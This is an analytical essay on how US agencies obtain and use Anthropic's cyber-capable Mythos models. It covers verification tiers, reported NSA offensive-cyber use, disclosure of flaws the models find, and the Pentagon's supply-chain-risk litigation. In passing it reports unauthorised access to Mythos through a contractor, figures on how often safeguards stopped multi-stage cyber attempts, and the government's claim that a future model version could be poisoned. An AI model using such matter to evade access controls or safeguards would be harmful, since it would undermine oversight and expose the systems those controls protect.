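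On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation, The Next Web reported. The group got in through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry records no actual harm. The breach gave some support to the White House's security objection, because every organisation given access has employees and contractors who could lose or share a password.

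### Applying for Mythos 5.2

Over the summer and autumn Anthropic replaced its short list with an application process. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, the company's product for scanning code. Then, on 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced a single scheme with three tiers. Glasswing became part of it, and organisations that want Mythos 5.2, the current version, now apply to the same scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

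| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

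A higher tier gives the user the same models with fewer blocks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, making five attempts at each of ten challenges. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Defense Access is therefore still quite restrictive, which helps to explain why Anthropic is willing to grant it in two days.

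Individuals prove who they are with a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give a legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. For Red Team Access they also need evidence of competence, such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Applicants for the upper two tiers must attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic can check a company register, but it seems to rely on the applicant's word for much of the rest.

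Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and sets no deadline for these reviews. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, so they kept an advantage over later applicants.

Government teams can apply too, but a spy agency would be uncomfortable with some of the conditions. A government red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses) has to give Anthropic its name, its leader's name and its approximate size. Anthropic also retains data on users' activity by default to look for misuse, which could leave a private company with a record of the weaknesses an intelligence agency had been looking for. Organisations can get exemptions, and Anthropic has been developing a way for them to keep the data in cloud storage they control.

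Since 30 November, approved public-sector teams have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate for government work. Anthropic says this is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

These public programmes do not cover everything the NSA might want to do. A government red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test. OpenAI similarly limits its users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The NSA can get permission to test the Pentagon's networks but not China's, so it would need a separate arrangement with the developer to look for ways into foreign networks.

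The NSA appears to have an arrangement with Anthropic, although nearly all the details come from unnamed sources. The first report came in April, when two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said that other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. By then, the Pentagon had moved to cut Anthropic off as a supply-chain risk and was arguing in court that using the company's tools threatened national security.

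In June the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it to use Mythos and adapt it for specialised purposes (relayed in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The newspaper's sources expected the model to help the agency get into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then used it to test Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, and only then began to explore offensive uses.

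Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* summarises an August *New York Times* report, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. The agency was reportedly testing the defences of US military networks and finding out how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One also says the agency had obtained "carveouts" with the company, but does not describe them.

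These reports are consistent enough that the NSA almost certainly used Mythos, but they are much less clear about what "offensive" means. Finding a weakness in a foreign network is preparation for a break-in, but an agency may never carry one out, and none of the reports establishes that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign government's systems. Officials have confirmed very little on the record. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has discussed the agency's interest in commercial models but has not said which ones it uses.

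Anthropic's position is more consistent than it may look. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Helping the NSA spy on foreign governments is neither of these. A company can object to those two uses and still think American intelligence should have the best tools, particularly if it expects rival countries to have similar ones soon.

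### Senator Warner's claim

In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. *The Economist* repeated the remark, and many people online took it to mean that AI had overrun the country's secret networks.

According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a US official then told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise to test the security of internal networks. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* also describes it as a controlled test, so nobody lost control of a model and no outside attacker got in.

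In the correction, the official did not say how many systems the model had entered or how long it had taken, which are the interesting parts of Warner's claim. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers presumably started the model inside them, whereas a foreign attacker would first have to get in by other means. It also matters whether anyone was defending the networks at the time. The claimed speed is believable, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra later got through AISI's Zero Energy range in hours too.

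It is unclear which Mythos model the NSA used. Chomsky names Mythos 5, but Warner, as quoted by Defense One, says only "Mythos". Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June and switched it off three days later. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. The NSA may have had Mythos 5 before the launch, or it may have tested Mythos Preview. Outsiders can safely conclude only that the NSA tested a Mythos model against American classified networks and that its director raised the results with a senior senator.

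### Who can end an agency's access

When officials say that an agency has "access" to a model, they may mean several different things. Defense One distinguishes between using a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, and receiving a model only to test the security of classified networks. The agency's dependence on the developer varies accordingly:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can end access |
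|---|---|---|
| Company-hosted service | Federal customers using GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's enterprise service | The developer can close the account or tighten the safeguards at once |
| Copy in a government environment | Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | The developer can withdraw its approval, and the cloud operator can stop running the model. On a classified network that the developer cannot reach, it would probably need the agency's cooperation |
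| Testing only | An NSA red team trying Mythos on internal networks | The developer can end the programme that authorises the test. Otherwise access stops when the test does |

Under any of these arrangements, the agency can stop using a model. Another part of the government can also cut the agency off by ordering the developer to stop supplying the model. The NSA lost access this way in June.

The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chomsky, the restrictions covered foreign nationals, including citizens of the other Five Eyes countries, and Americans abroad. By that account, they did not apply to American analysts at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. But Anthropic complied by disabling both models on 12 June, and some of the agency's analysts then learned that they too would lose Mythos 5.

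The loss was only partial because different teams had different arrangements. One person familiar with the matter told Defense One about the notice to analysts, and another said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the technology under prior agreements. The official who had corrected Warner said that the agency's red teams, which check American classified networks for security holes, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme. If that is right, the red teams lost their best tool, while colleagues with an older agreement may have been able to keep using an older model.

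A different government department ended the arrangement for its own reasons, though it may not have intended to. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had sought this outcome. The administration had lifted the restrictions by late August. Before then, at least some of the NSA's work with Mythos had probably stopped or moved to a weaker model, though no one has said publicly how much.

### The June directive and "all the models"

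On 5 June, one week before the shutdown, President Trump signed a directive meant to prevent this kind of dependence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role to form "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in the best models from several companies.

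The directive also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their people depend on, stop them using it, or make it worse. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements are hard to reconcile with how developers supply closed models, because a contract cannot physically stop a company from switching off a model it hosts. It only gives the agency a claim against the company afterwards. Anthropic's published rules for its verification programme also let the company narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. To satisfy the directive fully, an agency would need a copy of the model on machines the developer cannot reach, and terms that let it keep using that copy.

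Even that would not have addressed what happened in June, because the clause is about companies and adversaries, not the Commerce Department. Having several suppliers would have helped more. The order covered two Anthropic models, so a team also set up to use OpenAI's models could have switched to them. The team would still have lost some time, because models have different strengths and engineers had reportedly been adapting Mythos to the NSA's needs.

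Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. But they can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include testing, sharing threat intelligence and urgent operations. An agency could use an exception to keep a supplier that is in a dispute with the rest of the government, as the NSA was already doing with Anthropic. The directive also orders a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities. If the government ran models on its own machines, it would have less reason to object when a developer took on 70 more customers.

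Kosiba told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and was having many conversations with the companies building the most advanced ones. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, Defense One reported. He also said that people would always have to check the agency's use of AI against the law.

By December the NSA seems to have come closer to what Kosiba wanted. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He also described it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking systems with them. If so, the NSA is now helping to judge how dangerous these models are while also wanting to use them.

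## Who learns of the software flaws the models find

An agency with access to a cyber-capable model can also get a list of unfixed software flaws that the model has found. Both defenders and spies can use such a list, so it matters who learns of each flaw and how early.

### From a crash to a patch

Anthropic has described how it handled an early flaw that Claude found in the Firefox browser. A researcher reproduced the bug in a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues then confirmed it. They filed a report in Mozilla's bug tracker with a proposed patch that Claude had written and they had checked. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla eventually encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one.

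Hundreds of projects now have the same problem. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms, which reproduce suspected flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports for the people who maintain the software. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives totals for open-source software for the year to 2 November. Anthropic's policy does not require it to tell a government agency at any stage, but an agency could still find out:

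| Stage | Findings | How a US agency could learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A model reports a possible flaw | 37,966 | The agency is running the model itself, or the developer chooses to tell it |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed | The developer chooses to tell it |
| The maintainer receives a report | 5,087 | The maintainer tells it, or Anthropic passes an unanswered report to an outside coordinator with government ties |
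| The maintainer releases a patch | 629 | It compares the old and new code, as anyone can |
| Anthropic publishes the details | Not given | It reads them |

The 37,966 candidates cannot all be counted as real flaws. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises the candidates that look most serious, and the 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

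As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, leaving thousands of reports without a known fix. This figure should rise, since some of the reports were recent. Anthropic also has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. These would be the most valuable to a spy agency because the maintainers may not know about them.

Anthropic's deadline for publishing is 90 days for reports made before the end of 2026. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an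 outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers without giving them more time or staff. If patching stays this slow, Anthropic will have to publish many unpatched flaws or make many exceptions. It may already have been making exceptions in June, when VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed even though the 90-day deadline had passed.

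Anthropic publishes a record of each finding before it reveals what the flaw is. The record is a hash, a long string computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once they are published, anyone can recompute it and check that Anthropic has not altered them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the entry gains a severity rating when the maintainer gets the report, but does not name the project until the disclosure period ends. A spy agency reading the list would therefore learn that serious flaws exist, but not which projects contain them.

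This process covers only flaws that Anthropic finds itself. Members of Project Glasswing first worked under confidentiality agreements, which some of them had requested. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May so that members could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. A bank in the programme could then warn a regulator or another bank about a flaw it had found.

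### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The government has also set up its own clearinghouse for these findings. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the June order, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, prevent duplicate scans of the same software, and get the most important patches out first. The order's full text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not give the NSA a separate role in the clearinghouse or specify what the agency may do with flaws it learns about there.

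The clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. It receives reports through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's federally funded Software Engineering Institute. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already collecting and validating flaws, but that they were still building a way to share the information without leaks. They also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

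The government does not seem to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or how many patches have resulted. A CISA fact sheet in August described software for taking in AI-generated reports, validating them and removing duplicates, but Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear a month after launch. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the government did not name the participating companies at launch, though Anthropic had said it would join.

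The people in charge have been changing too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was due to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month the White House said it was reorganising its cyber operations and policy after a leadership shake-up, according to *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026).

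Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some kinds of legal liability when they share information about threats and flaws. A stopgap measure extends those protections only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. A senior White House official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Some companies may hesitate to share information even with the law in place. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to Pape (2026) in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*.

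The same law lets federal agencies use the information they receive only to protect systems and for a short list of other purposes, such as responding to threats to life and prosecuting certain crimes. This seems to rule out using a flaw reported under the law to spy on a foreign government. If Congress lets the law lapse, companies that report flaws after that could lose this safeguard along with the protection from lawsuits.

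### Flaws the NSA might want to keep

The NSA is responsible for both defence and spying, which gives it a conflict of interest over unpatched flaws. For more than five years it reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit it had built for a flaw in Windows, until someone stole it. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit the next month. In May a worm called WannaCry used it to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

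US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a qualifying flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to their work and whether they agree with the proposed decision. If the agencies can't agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce. The board considers how widely the software is used, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. Every year, it reconsiders each flaw it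 has kept secret.

The public knows little about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but did not say how many they had kept. Even a high disclosure rate may not be very reassuring, since agencies could be disclosing minor flaws and keeping the most useful ones.

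The charter applies only to flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known", and it counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If Anthropic has already told the maintainer about a flaw, the process therefore does not apply, even though the flaw may stay unpatched for months. If the NSA learned of such a flaw, it could use it without the board's approval, although the information-sharing law might forbid this if the report came through Gold Eagle. If a company tells the government before it tells the maintainer, the flaw arguably does qualify, but the charter mainly covers flaws that agencies discover themselves. The rule is clearer for flaws that outsiders report in civilian agencies' own systems, because a 2020 CISA directive forbids those agencies from submitting them to the process.

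When an agency finds a flaw using a company's model, the charter should apply as it would to any other discovery. The Pentagon's top technology official said in May that it was already using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. By July, CPO Magazine was citing reports that CISA, which did not have the model in April, was also using it to look for weaknesses. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to test Microsoft's software, and any new flaw it found there would be very useful for both its spying and its defensive work. However, the charter makes an exception for information covered by agreements with outside partners, and the NSA's terms with Anthropic are not public.

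Models that find flaws quickly weaken the case for keeping those flaws secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND, estimated that someone else would find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. An agency could reasonably accept that risk. The rate is probably much higher now that several companies' models can search the same code, and it excludes flaws that an enemy finds and keeps secret. Officials who consider each flaw individually also could not keep up if an agency began finding thousands.

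### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies that supply network hardware or software in China to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in their products within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also forbid people from giving unpublished details of flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw and told Log4j's maintainers.

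*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. It found that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency that also hacks foreign networks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely reason. This is decent circumstantial evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports and have had more flaws to use, but neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

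The rule can also apply to flaws that American models find. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a Chinese supplier, the supplier has two days to tell its government, while Anthropic is prepared to wait weeks or months for a patch. Chinese officials could therefore learn of the flaw before any US agency does, even if Americans also use the software. China has no public counterpart to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there argues for patching first.

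### Whether one list would help

The best argument for a central list is that it would save maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, from reading the same report many times. Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another. Several companies using similar models will presumably send duplicates more often than one company does.

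The government also knows things a maintainer does not, such as which industries foreign hackers are targeting. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the executive branch should use a clearinghouse to set priorities and share guidance. An operator that cannot easily patch an old industrial system, for example, needs advice on how else to protect it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that explaining a flaw and what to do about it was "a really important role for the government".

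But people still have to confirm the flaws and write the patches. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told the same outlet that the Carnegie Mellon team handling reports could not afford enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months in a government queue before reaching anyone who can fix the flaw. The list would also be incomplete, since most researchers will still go to the maintainer first. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor thinks the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role.

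Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target", because one break-in could give a thief what would otherwise take attacks on many separate projects. The Treasury's recent security record adds to this concern. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that the department's financial crimes network, FinCEN, disclosed unauthorised access to some of its systems in November, and that Chinese state-backed groups had been accused of breaching the department in 2024 and 2025. Nothing suggests that the November intruders reached Gold Eagle, whose reports arrive through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

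Lists of unpatched flaws could still be stolen if the government were kept out. Anthropic already holds a large stock of such flaws, and industry groups have started several coordination programmes of their own. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours decentralised disclosure led by the industry and offers Glasswing as a model, but a company running such a programme also accumulates flaws worth stealing. The danger depends mostly on how many unpatched flaws each list contains and how long they remain on it.

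A more specific worry is that the NSA could hoard flaws from a government list. Even without suppressing a report, the agency could gain time to use a flaw by taking a few extra weeks to confirm it or pass it on, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary backlog. The government could make such delays easier to spot by publishing how long reports take to reach maintainers. Moussouris has called for a baseline for judging the clearinghouse's results, and these times would be a good place to start.

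## The Pentagon's power as a customer

The Pentagon can bargain with AI developers over how it uses their models because it pays for them and controls access to military networks. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon went further and tried to cut the company off from much of its other business. Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, so hacking was not in dispute. But every developer of a cyber-capable model could see what might happen if it turned the Pentagon down.

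### How buying gives leverage

A developer usually sells a model with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do with it. The customer can ask for fewer restrictions, and is in a good position to insist if it can buy a similar model elsewhere.

A company also can't sell to classified networks until the Pentagon clears it. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Such arrangements also give the Pentagon some information, because it and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes onto military systems, though they can only test the models that Anthropic offers.

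The threat of exclusion is more powerful because it affects the supplier's other customers. Many companies do both military and civilian work, and most would drop one AI model among several rather than lose their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, if they took full effect, would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so the loss would be at least twenty times as large. Anthropic gave this estimate while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, but even a much lower one would far exceed the value of the contract.

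### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

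Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also thought surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. A promise to obey the law would not stop an agency from lawfully buying records of people's movements and having a model turn them into profiles of millions of Americans, a task that would take far too many human analysts.

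On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Amodei was exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails stayed polite, but the disagreement reached the press, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and weapons.

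Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted.

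A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products, with a deadline of 180 days.

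### What other companies signed

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post and published excerpts from the contract. The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the wording that Anthropic had refused. They also forbid using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced a new clause barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

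The difference would matter if the Pentagon changed its policy to let some weapons fire without human approval. Anthropic's terms would still forbid using Claude in them. OpenAI's published weapons clause would seem to allow the use of its models, although OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two signed it. Outsiders can't tell from the published excerpts whether the contract would allow this use.

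OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a rival that had just won a contract as Anthropic lost its place. Anthropic had less technical control over its own military models. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could enforce its usage policy only through the contract. If both companies described their arrangements accurately, the Pentagon punished the supplier that was less able to interfere with its work.

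Other developers reportedly accepted similar terms. Press reports in February said xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly included a statement that its models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful decisions. Google therefore seems to have recorded its objections without gaining much power to enforce them.

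### The two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Both deal with suppliers that might sabotage government technology, but they differ in ways that mattered in court:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Information technology more broadly, including cloud services |
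| Main safeguards | A written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Similar findings, plus notice to the company and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | A federal appeals court, here the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws let the Pentagon restrict a supplier's customers by excluding the supplier from subcontracts as well as from the Pentagon's own purchases. But neither lets the Pentagon ban all dealings with the supplier. Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude in software for a military command system, and also to schedule repairs for an airline. The Pentagon could use either law to stop the first use but not the second. Hegseth's announcement covered both, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported banning the second.

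Contractors could not be sure how far the ban reached, and a cautious company will often do more than the law requires when its largest customer is angry. The regulations under section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, but the chief information officer's memo applied the ban to all defence industry contracts. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, warned that they might also receive instructions from the larger companies they supplied. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to defence.

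### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, but not the one under section 4713, which Anthropic had challenged in the other court. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

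On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", but the court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. In the meantime, contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

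Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation in her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was designated, and that an open disagreement over contract terms is not the covert sabotage the law describes. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence, as the rules required.

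The ruling also considered whether Anthropic could sabotage Claude. Michael had warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. That is possible in principle, and tests could miss it, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

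Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 on 25 September, ruling 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition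 of a supply-chain risk.

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary". But it can't explain all of it, because the judges also drew different conclusions about the officials' motives. Whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech depends mostly on those motives.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed panel rulings that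 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and it seems not to have done so by early December.

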